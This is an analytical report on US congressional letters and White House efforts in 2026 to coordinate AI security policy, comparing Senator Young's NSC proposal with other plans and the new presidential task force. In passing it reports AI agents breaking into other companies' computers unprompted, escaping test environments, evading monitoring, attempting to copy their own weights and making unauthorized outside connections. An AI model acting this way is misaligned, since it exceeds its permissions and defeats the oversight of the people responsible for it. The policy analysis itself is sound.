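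Several of the September letters were about Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (2026) announced one of these letters on September 18. Five days later, Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues sent another, asking for a formal agreement and technical ways to check that both countries kept it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

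The table gives each sender's party (D for Democrat, R for Republican). None of the eight letters has a known public reply, although departments often answer members privately.

| Sender | Date | Recipient | Request | Deadline | Known reply or later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassan (D) and Ernst (R) | December 2, 2025 | Cairncross | Answers to six questions about the Chinese hacking campaign | January 9, 2026 | None known |
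| Schumer (D) | May 7, 2026 | Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin | A plan for AI-enabled hacking that covers state and local governments | July 1 | None known |
| 35 House members (19 R, 16 D) | May 13 | Cairncross | A joint process with industry to handle flaws that AI finds | Briefing in 30 days, written answer in 45 | No reply known, but a related group existed by July |
| Banks (R) | May 13, released May 14 | Bessent, Cairncross, Kratsios, Lutnick and Rubio | A staff briefing on reporting duties, voluntary agreements and China | 60 days | None known |
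| Budd (R) | June 26 | Cairncross and Kratsios | Let CAISI keep testing and publishing | None | No reply known, but CAISI published a joint test in July |
| Warner, Gillibrand, Schiff, Coons and Kelly (all D) | August 3, released August 4 | Rubio, Bessent, Lutnick, Kratsios, Cairncross and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles | The standards, legal powers and offices behind limits on AI models | 30 days after receipt | None known |
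| Cantwell (D) and 16 colleagues | September 23 | Trump | A formal agreement with China on frontier AI | None stated | No reply known, but the two countries announced a dialogue |
| Problem Solvers Caucus (both parties) | September 24 | Trump | Work with China on testing and incident reports, and consequences for attacks on infrastructure | None stated | No reply known, but the two countries announced a dialogue |

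### The closest earlier requests

The House letter of May 13 is the most similar to Young's. Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, headed the list of signers. They asked Cairncross to bring federal agencies and industry together, much as Young later asked Rubio to do, but they also specified what the process should produce. Under their proposal, CISA would lead the work on software flaws and CAISI would help evaluate models (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026).

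The members were preparing for a large number of vulnerability reports. Anthropic had said in April that more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found remained unpatched. The members wanted a plan for checking reports, removing duplicates and deciding what to fix first. They also wanted the government to identify the software that much other software depends on, without giving attackers a list of targets.

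Some of their requests went beyond software repair. They wanted officials to plan for the theft of a powerful model and for the release of an equally capable foreign one, and to brief Congress promptly when a new capability threatened infrastructure. They also asked whether the law was adequate for cases where "involuntary patching may be necessary", which presumably means installing a fix without the owner's consent.

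The administration did part of this within weeks, when Trump's June 2 order called for a clearinghouse for software flaws. But officials were working on an order before the House letter went out, so the members may have had little to do with it. The deadline for their briefing was June 12, the day Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. In the letter, the members had asked for clear criteria for limiting access to such models.

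Senator Jim Banks raised harder questions about what companies should have to do. In the letter his office released on May 14, he asked when the government should require developers to share their models, test results and other security information. He also asked which incidents they should have to report immediately, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's attempt to copy its own weights out of the company. Finally, he asked what would happen if a company withheld information "for financial or political reasons", a problem that Young's proposed talks would not solve.

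Banks was skeptical of arms control with China. He suggested that officials raise a measure with Beijing only if the United States would want to adopt it even knowing that China might cheat. NSC discussions would easily meet this standard because they would be useful whatever China did.

The August letter from five Democratic senators, including Young's frequent partner Mark Kelly, points to a danger in private talks. According to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), the senators asked what legal powers officials relied on when they told a company to change a model, "formally or informally", perhaps with an implied threat of export controls. They also asked how officials recorded such requests. NSC meetings would be a natural place to make them, and journalists and companies' competitors could not use the Freedom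 of Information Act to get the minutes, because a federal appeals court ruled in 1996 that the council is not subject to it.

### Was the request unusual for a Republican?

Young's request was not very unusual. Before September 24, at least 22 other Republicans had signed letters asking the administration to act on AI and security. Nineteen were House members, including James Baird and Erin Houchin of Indiana, Young's state, and the other three were Senators Joni Ernst, Jim Banks and Ted Budd. Representative Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania, who co-chairs the Problem Solvers Caucus, sent his letter to Trump on the same day as Young's.

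Still, only four of the more than fifty Republican senators, Young among them, were behind these letters. Republicans seem to have been more willing to sign when the subject was hackers and software flaws than when it was limits on AI itself. More than half of the signers of the May letter to Cairncross were Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reported that Republicans were seven of the 26 founding members of a House caucus on AI safety in November. The comparison is rough because joining a caucus takes more commitment than signing a letter.

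Young's request took a little courage, because Trump had called the warnings about AI a hoax that same month. But Young was warning about attackers, and nobody in the administration denied that they existed, so he could ask for talks without contradicting the president.

### What the NSC could contribute

Access to intelligence is the best reason to involve the NSC. If officials told a developer that Russian hackers were studying a particular make of grid controller, the company could test its models on that controller and watch for customers who asked about it. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, makes a similar case in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), where she writes that companies need real threat data to design safeguards that work.

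Secrecy makes this difficult because few people at AI companies have security clearances, and employees who are not US citizens generally can't get them. Hersman, who once directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, suggests clearing a small group of experts and briefing others on single topics as needed. Officials can also write a less classified version of a report that leaves out how they got the information. The NSC could ask the intelligence agencies to do these things fairly quickly.

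It could also help settle disputes like the one between the Treasury and Cairncross's office, because the National Security Advisor can take them to the president.

Talks also had the attraction of speed, since the Senate's safety bill was stalling and Rubio could have sent out invitations the next day. Antitrust law might still have limited what the guests discussed. Rival companies that agree to delay their models, even for good reasons, may be sued for collusion, so their lawyers might advise them not to discuss delays.

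Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks tried to remove this obstacle in July with an amendment to the annual defense bill. Its text in the Congressional Record (2026) would let companies exchange information about AI security risks, including the risk that someone loses control of critical infrastructure. Companies could also agree to delay a release if they first notified the Attorney General in writing. Companies that were sued would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only for security. Price-fixing would remain illegal.

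Without such a law, the NSC could still hear from companies one at a time. Hersman also cites a 2014 statement by the federal antitrust agencies as a precedent for sharing information without these problems. The legal risk is therefore a weak reason not to hold the meetings, though it does justify planning them carefully.

### Objections to the talks

The talks would bind nobody, but some of the officials present would already have legal powers. Commerce had enough power to act against Anthropic in June, but it disagreed with the company about how serious the jailbreak was. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went along. If the two sides had already been meeting regularly, they might have settled more of the facts before the order instead of during the 18 days after it.

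This reply works for emergencies, when officials are willing to use those powers, but it is much weaker for routine precautions. For example, the NSC could have recommended a stronger test environment to OpenAI but could not have required one.

The most serious weakness of Young's proposal is that the government powers that make the talks worth holding also give companies a reason to say little. An executive who described a worrying test result to the NSC would in effect be telling Commerce, which could then restrict the model. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on defense policy, warned that voluntary sharing "likely will prove insufficient over time" as companies have more to lose by being open. The companies would get intelligence in return, which might be enough to keep them talking, and officials could compare some of their statements with CAISI's tests. But those tests are voluntary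 too, and a company may not know what its own AI agents are doing.

Some of the work would also duplicate existing government work. Executive Order 14409 already provided for voluntary reviews and a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse in July as a coordination group for AI developers and providers of essential services. According to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), the group included developers of open models, though Cairncross did not say which ones.

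The July group deals with flaws in software. The NSC could discuss who is trying to exploit those flaws, what AI agents have done without instructions, and how the government would respond to a blackout. But the same few security experts would probably have to attend both groups' meetings. Young's idea makes the most sense if the NSC takes up only what the July group can't resolve or can't discuss without classified intelligence.

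Another problem was that the NSC had lost much of its staff. It had about 350 people in the spring of 2025, and officials planned to cut around half, according to The Daily Beast's *White House slashing staff at National Security Council in half*. On May 23, the administration put more than 100 of them on leave, Atwood, Maher and Marquardt reported in *More than 100 National Security Council staffers put on administrative leave*. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Downsizes National Security Council in Latest Staff Cuts* (2025) also described a restructuring that could halve the council, which would leave roughly 175 people.

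Robert O'Brien, a National Security Advisor in Trump's first term, wanted to go further. Bowman and Ordoñez (2025), in *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup*, quote his proposal for 60 policy staff, the number President Eisenhower had. O'Brien counted about 110 at the end of Trump's first term. His figures probably leave out support staff, so they are hard to compare with the 350. It is unclear how many people worked at the NSC when Young wrote, or how many of them knew much about AI.

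The council was also going to have fewer committees and meetings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration places dozens of National Security Council officials on leave*, which cited Politico. Young was therefore asking for a new series of meetings at a council whose leaders had wanted fewer.

A few people could still run a monthly meeting, because most of the technical knowledge would come from the NSA, CAISI and the companies. Fox News reported that many of the aides who left had been on loan from departments such as State and the Pentagon. The NSC could borrow some of them back. Former NSC officials told Fox News in 2025 that it was too early to say whether the smaller council would be more efficient or ill-equipped. The cuts would matter most to Young's proposal after each meeting, when someone has to press departments for answers and check whether companies have kept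 their promises.

### A weekly council and a fusion center

Two former officials had published more ambitious plans that summer. Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed an "AI risks council" in an essay that the Oman Observer published on August 25 as *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet top intelligence and security officials every week to review incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including what the intelligence agencies knew about Chinese models.

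Easterly compared the AI incidents of that summer with the scattered warnings that officials did not put together before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Her council would deliberately consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of the latest signs and what the government should do if it were true. After each meeting it would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in what members knew and the steps they recommended.

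One senior White House official would receive the assessment and be responsible for acting on it. That person could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly had helped build a similar partnership at CISA, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. She thought it had lacked a regular schedule and a way to turn discussion into action, and she warned that the new council must not become "just another discussion group". Young's proposal includes a regular schedule but, as far as is known, does not require any official to act.

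Easterly wrote that the council would need no new agency or law. That is true of the meetings and the assessment, but the official could order an agency to test a model only if the developer handed it over, which no federal law required. Her plan therefore depends on companies' cooperation, as Young's does, although a weekly meeting would make it easier to notice when a company stayed silent.

Hersman's plan, published on July 15, calls for a permanent "AI Threat Fusion Center" with its own secure offices, computers and cleared staff, some on loan from AI companies. Government and industry would exchange secret information every day, and the staff would run classified tests of frontier models. The center would begin with biological risks, because companies and agencies already have ways to share information about cyberattacks but hardly any for biological weapons. In one study she cites,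 AI models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists, although the study tested knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon.

To encourage candor, she would bar officials from punishing companies based on what they told the center, and give companies that shared information in good faith some protection from lawsuits. Companies would report suspicious behavior and worrying test results, but not records that identified ordinary users. The NSC would struggle to promise companies the same protection from punishment, because its meetings would include departments that enforce rules.

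A center like this would take time to set up, and some of the protections might require Congress to change export control law. Hersman hoped to use the national security memorandum Trump signed on June 5, which gave departments 120 days to build partnerships with industry. If the period began that day, it ended on October 3, nine days after Young's letter.

Hersman's model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence from many agencies. President George W. Bush created it by executive order in August 2004, and Congress put it into law that December. It belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which was losing staff in July 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the cuts had largely spared the center but hollowed out the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for all the intelligence agencies. The cuts had thus done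 less damage to her model than to the council, whose work resembled the assessments Easterly wanted.

### An AI model that can damage grid controls

The three plans would lead to different results in a case close to Young's warning. Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model on a simulated power company. The model gets from the office network into the control system and operates the switches in a way that would wreck expensive equipment. This is plausible because a version of Mythos completed a simpler industrial test in May.

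The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* calls the people who first notice such a capability "finders", and explains that others need lead time to prepare. If the model has exploited one flaw in one product, the finders should probably go to the July coordination group, since the manufacturer can write a patch for utilities to install. A model that succeeds against many kinds of equipment is harder to deal with, because no single patch would help.

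An executive at the company who had met the right official through Young's talks would more likely telephone the same day than wait for the next meeting, which might be up to 30 days away if the NSC met monthly. NSC staff could then alert the Energy Department, the NSA and CISA. Someone would also have to tell the power companies. Cantwell and Mike Rounds addressed this in November by including infrastructure operators in their request for similar talks, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

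The developer could act fastest, by postponing the release and limiting which employees could use the model. The NSC could not order either step, though Commerce might try export controls again. Under a 2015 law, the Energy Secretary can order utilities to take emergency measures, but only after the president declares in writing that an attack on the grid has happened or is imminent. A test result alone would probably not justify that declaration. If intelligence showed that hostile hackers had a similar model, the NSC would be well suited to prepare one.

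Under Easterly's plan, the council would learn of the result within a week if the company reported it at the first opportunity. The members would have to include it in their written assessment, and the responsible official would then have to decide what to do. That official could have the NSA repeat the test, if the company allowed it, or call an emergency meeting with utilities. Because the assessment would be secret, someone would first have to write a version that the utilities' engineers could read.

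The fusion center could receive the report over a secure line within hours. Its analysts could check whether foreign hackers were already inside American power companies and whether anyone had stolen the model, then send utilities a warning that did not reveal the sources. But they could not force utilities to act, and a center that began with biological risks might not have anyone who understood substations. It is also unclear whether Hersman's protections would stop Commerce from restricting the model. She rules out punitive action, but officials could argue that an export ban was a precaution.

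The center would probably handle this case best once it existed. Until then, the NSC could do much of the same work if Rubio named someone to take urgent calls between meetings and decide who else had to know. The utilities would still depend on the developer's willingness to report what it found. A rule like the one Banks raised in May, requiring companies to report certain discoveries at once, would help the utilities more than the choice among the three plans.

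## The White House task force and the November disruptions, October to December 2026

There is no public record that Marco Rubio or the NSC answered Young, or that the council held the discussions he wanted. Young made no known later statement about the letter, and it is unclear what else he did on AI that fall. Rubio may have replied privately, and NSC staff could have met developers without announcing it. But within ten days of the letter, Trump had put a different group in charge of coordinating federal AI policy.

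### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House presented its accord with AI executives and an executive order on "super intelligence" on September 29. The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

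On Sunday, October 4, Trump announced a task force to follow up, the Super Intelligence Force. Trump had taken to calling all AI "super intelligence", so the group's work isn't limited to AI that is smarter than people. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

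Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks also belong to the force. The vice president and the two secretaries also sit on the NSC, and the Director of National Intelligence advises the NSC. The force therefore included several people Young might have expected at an NSC discussion, but it was separate from the NSC, and its announced members did not include Rubio.

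The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. That period began on October 15, when the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). This makes the deadline February 12, 2027.

At the same meeting, the members agreed to commission a separate report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The report will evaluate risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The first area includes attacks on hospitals and power grids. The third could cover an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without being told to, as an OpenAI agent did in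 July.

The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton told CNBC the meeting was "very good" and built on the September accord.

### Incident reports and self-regulation

The task force's most concrete plan is a system for AI developers to report incidents to the government. Michael will build it, and it should give officials early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. In the week of the first meeting, the four leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Their first case, according to Stan, was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

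The leaders did not announce a deadline for reports or a penalty for missing one, although their warning sounded like a rule. How well the system works will depend on details that were still undecided in October, such as whether a company must report an agent that leaves its test environment but does no damage, and whether officials will tell the victim. Australia learned of the breach of its Medicare portal about three months late, and a report sent only to Washington might not have helped.

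Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed. OpenAI's monitoring took eight days to raise an alert about the Hugging Face break-in. Prompt reporting therefore depends on good monitoring inside the company, which the task force could encourage but had not required.

The leaders have some legal powers through their regular jobs. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, and it has often sued businesses that broke their published privacy promises. Ferguson might do the same to a developer that broke the accord, though he would have to show that the broken promise mattered to consumers. The Pentagon can take its contracts elsewhere. It was also still in court with Anthropic, so the company's lawyers may hesitate to send a Pentagon official a frank account of a failed test.

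Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. He would know this model well from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020. The SEC supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them from the business.

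But that body is effective largely because federal law requires most brokers to join it and gives the SEC power over its rules. If Clayton set up an AI version without Congress, membership would be voluntary, and a company could leave if it disliked a rule. Six frontier developers are working with the White House on the accord, according to Daws. Makers of Chinese open models would probably never join the new body. It might still be useful for agreeing on technical standards, such as how to isolate a hacking test from the internet, since developers know the most about this and all of them suffer when one of them fails badly.

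### How the force compares with Young's request

The task force covers much of what Young wanted the NSC to cover, but there is no evidence that his letter led to it. The more obvious causes were the summer's incidents, the calls for a slowdown in September and the accord, which the White House must already have been preparing when he wrote.

| | Young's request | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
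| Leader | Rubio, through the NSC | Clayton, who reports to Trump and Wiles |
| AI developers | Would join the discussions | The force will consult them, but they are not members |
| Hospitals, utilities and other operators | Not among the participants he named | Trump promised to consult infrastructure providers |
| Schedule | Recurring | A report within 120 days |
| Subject | AI threats to national security | AI's risks and opportunities, and the government's role |
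| Written product | None known | The force's own report and one from the science advisers |
| Incident reporting | None known | A system for developers, still to be built |
| New legal duties for companies | None known | None discussed at the first meeting |

On paper, the task force goes further than Young's request, with a deadline, a written product and a plan for reporting incidents. Trump also said it would consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Including infrastructure providers improves on Young's list of participants, since they have to install the patches.

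Young's recurring talks would have two advantages over the task force: they would continue after February, and they would concentrate on security threats. It is unclear what the task force will do once it has reported. Its assignment is also much wider, and Trump's first stated aim for it was to keep America ahead in AI. Members who must cover economic opportunity, biological weapons and the government's whole role in AI within 120 days may not spend long on problems such as old hospital scanners.

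The task force's discussions could also be quite different from the ones Young requested. He wanted developers, security experts and officials to talk to one another, partly so that they would all understand the threat better. The task force might only collect each company's views separately. Gold reported that it would engage with frontier developers throughout its work, which could mean either approach.

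One worry about moving the work out of the NSC was losing the council's access to secret intelligence, which was the best reason to involve it. Clayton's role addresses this because he oversees the agencies that collect that intelligence. He can also bring in the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, with whom he will run a working group on the accord. But the task force adds another group to the six offices that already shared the work in September.

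Young may find Clayton easier to question than Rubio. Young sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, which held Clayton's confirmation hearing in July. Directors of National Intelligence, unlike National Security Advisors, regularly testify to the committee. Clayton could still decline to discuss the advice he gave Trump as head of the task force, but Young could at least ask him in person whether hospitals were on its agenda, in a closed session if the answer was classified.

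### Three more requests from senators

Two days after Trump announced the task force, Semafor reported that two Democratic senators had written to administration officials to ask how much the AI industry had influenced the voluntary review framework. The White House had finished the framework in August but still had not released it. The senators' question was reasonable, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all commented on a draft that the public never saw. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described the letter as part of a sustained push by Democrats for answers.

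Agencies routinely ask companies to comment on rules that affect them, usually in public, so that anyone can compare the draft, the comments and the final text. With the AI framework, outsiders could not tell whether a company had corrected a technical mistake or talked officials out of a useful safeguard.

Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, who had both worked with Young on AI, sent two letters that fall. The first, on October 13, went to Clayton and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked for a national response based on standards, testing, auditing and defensive AI.

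They wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. That number is alarming but hard to interpret, because an agent that tries the same blocked connection a thousand times may be logged as a thousand incidents. The number is a poor guide to how many cases did any harm, but it suggests that the published cases were a small part of what the companies had to sort through.

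Much of the October letter was about testing, a stronger form of oversight than the talks Young had requested. The senators wanted the Energy Department, its national laboratories and CAISI to be able to test advanced models for serious national security risks, with qualified outside testers to supplement them. They also asked the administration to give CAISI enough money and technical staff to keep up with new models.

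By then CAISI had its third name in under two years, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Young's bill with Cantwell would have written the previous name into law.

The second letter, dated November 17, went to Clayton alone and focused on cyberattacks. Like Young, Cantwell and Rounds asked for talks, in their case a meeting of AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators, federal agencies and the national laboratories, convened by the task force. But they also wanted the meetings to produce a plan that assigns jobs to agencies, sets measurable milestones and specifies the money and legal powers required. The Senate Commerce Committee published the full text of the letter.

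Their main idea was a "national cyber defense grand challenge", which built on proposals such as Operation Patchlight from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Participants would use AI to find and repair flaws in widely used software. They would have to show that AI could shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and effectively protecting against it, and NIST would develop independent ways to measure this.

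That is a good measure for hospitals and utilities because it counts protection, not just the release of a patch. The senators noted that organizations need permanent fixes and ways to shield exposed systems immediately. A hospital that can't change a scanner's software might block the kind of network traffic an attack requires while it waits for the manufacturer to fix it.

The senators also asked NIST to set standards for defensive AI agents. An agent with permission to rewrite a bank's software could introduce a new flaw or go beyond its instructions. The standards would cover secure test environments, limits on what agents can access, and continuous monitoring. The senators also wanted auditors to check whether organizations kept these controls working. As far as is known, Young's letter did not address defensive agents.

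### Software flaws, bank accounts and outages

*US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that the November letter came after nationwide technology, bank and flight outages. How long the outages lasted and what caused them are unclear. The timing explains why the letter got attention, but it is not evidence that AI caused the bank or flight outages. Cantwell and Rounds did not mention flights or attribute any bank outage to AI.

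They cited four other developments, and the evidence for AI's part in them varies a great deal.

The clearest case concerned PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind many websites. The senators wrote that AI uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP in October. Governments and companies shut down their websites to install patches. CNN reported that the problem could affect up to 70 percent of websites worldwide. The share at risk was probably lower, since not every site that uses PHP runs the faulty parts in a way that attackers can reach.

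AI caused this disruption by finding flaws, which led the owners to take their own sites offline. The senators did not say that anyone had attacked the sites first. Shutting down was probably sensible, given how quickly attackers can now use a published flaw. A city can manage for a day without its website, but a hospital that had to disconnect its patient records for the same reason would face delays in treatment even if no attacker ever appeared.

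In the second development, major American banks reported that unauthorized AI agents had accessed customers' accounts. In some cases, the banks could not tell whether a customer had sent the agent. A customer who gives an agent a password so that it can pay bills may look to the bank much like a thief using an agent with a stolen password. Banks feared that agents could see sensitive information or make payments without proper permission, and they were tightening their controls. The senators did not say that any customer had lost money.

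This problem differs from the one in Young's letter because many of the agents may have been doing what a customer wanted. It could still make real attacks harder to stop. If harmless agents become common, a bank can no longer treat automated activity as suspicious in itself, and blocking all agents will annoy customers. Hospitals may have the same problem once patients use agents to book appointments or collect test results.

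The third example was a series of cyberattacks in Japan that led to large data leaks at companies and financial institutions. The senators linked the attacks to threats "bolstered by the power of AI" but offered no evidence that the attackers had used AI. Large data thefts were common long before AI agents could help with them.

Finally, they described a security test by Cohere, a Canadian AI company, in which a Chinese model called Qwen tried to connect to a server in China without authorization. They acknowledged that this did not prove malicious intent. Cohere also competes with Qwen's maker, Alibaba, so a test by someone else would help. But the finding is directly relevant to a 2025 letter about DeepSeek in which Young and six colleagues asked the Commerce Department to look for back doors in Chinese open models. Such a search would include checking for unexplained connections to outside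 servers.

None of the four examples involved an attack that shut down an American hospital or power grid. The PHP case is the most useful for judging Young's warning because it shows that finding flaws faster can interrupt services even when defenders find them first.

### The encryption warning

At the start of December, US officials urged organizations to move faster to new forms of encryption, the mathematics that keeps data and passwords secret. They did so because of unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

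The same week, Anthropic published one of its internal models' findings on lattice cryptography, a newer kind of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency said this work was separate from the unpublished discoveries. One of Anthropic's papers described a new attack, but a panel of cryptographers found that it did not break the new American standards, and NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in them. Organizations could therefore go ahead with the switch to the standards, although the panel expected the attack to improve.

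It is not publicly known whether AI had any part in the unpublished discoveries. Hospitals and utilities will struggle to follow the advice quickly. Encryption is built into medical devices, electronic door locks and substation controllers, and some of this equipment can't be updated. Operators first have to find out where they use the old methods, then wait for suppliers or buy replacements.

Talks at the NSC could be valuable for this sort of problem. Officials knew something they could not publish, and the companies that had to act on it could not judge the urgency for themselves. A regular meeting with cleared experts would have given officials a place to explain more. The White House has coordinated such work before. In 2022, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that set 2035 as the target for moving federal systems to encryption that quantum computers can't break.

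### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, the two governments could later disagree about whether "involved" means approving each strike or only being able to switch the system off.

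Neither account mentions attacks on hospitals or power grids. Cantwell and the House's Problem Solvers Caucus had urged Trump in September to seek more specific commitments. The incident channel that the United States announced after the September summit was still the closest thing to a practical arrangement.

### Anthropic's draft bill and the new Congress

On October 16, the day after the task force's first meeting, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the outside evaluators who check models would not need a license.

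Requiring a court order would protect developers from the kind of sudden order that made Anthropic withdraw two models in June. But "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for a model that has not been released. Officials might have good evidence that the model could damage grid controls without being able to show that anyone was about to use it that way. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

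In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. When they take control in January 2027, they will chair every committee and can issue subpoenas. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The unpublished framework would be an obvious target, since Democrats have been asking about it in letters since August. The White House could resist by claiming that its internal advice is confidential, and such disputes can take years in court.

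Cantwell, now the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is in line to become its chair. The task force is due to report about six weeks after the new Congress convenes, so she could hold an early hearing on how it answered her letters.

Binding rules are also more likely than they were in September. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Most bills will also need 60 votes in the Senate, which Democrats are very unlikely to have alone.

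Young will lose his subcommittee chairmanship when Republicans become the minority. But Democrats who want Republican votes on AI have good reason to approach him, because he has already written AI bills with Cantwell, Kelly, Heinrich and Booker. Mandatory testing or incident reports would go further than those bills do.
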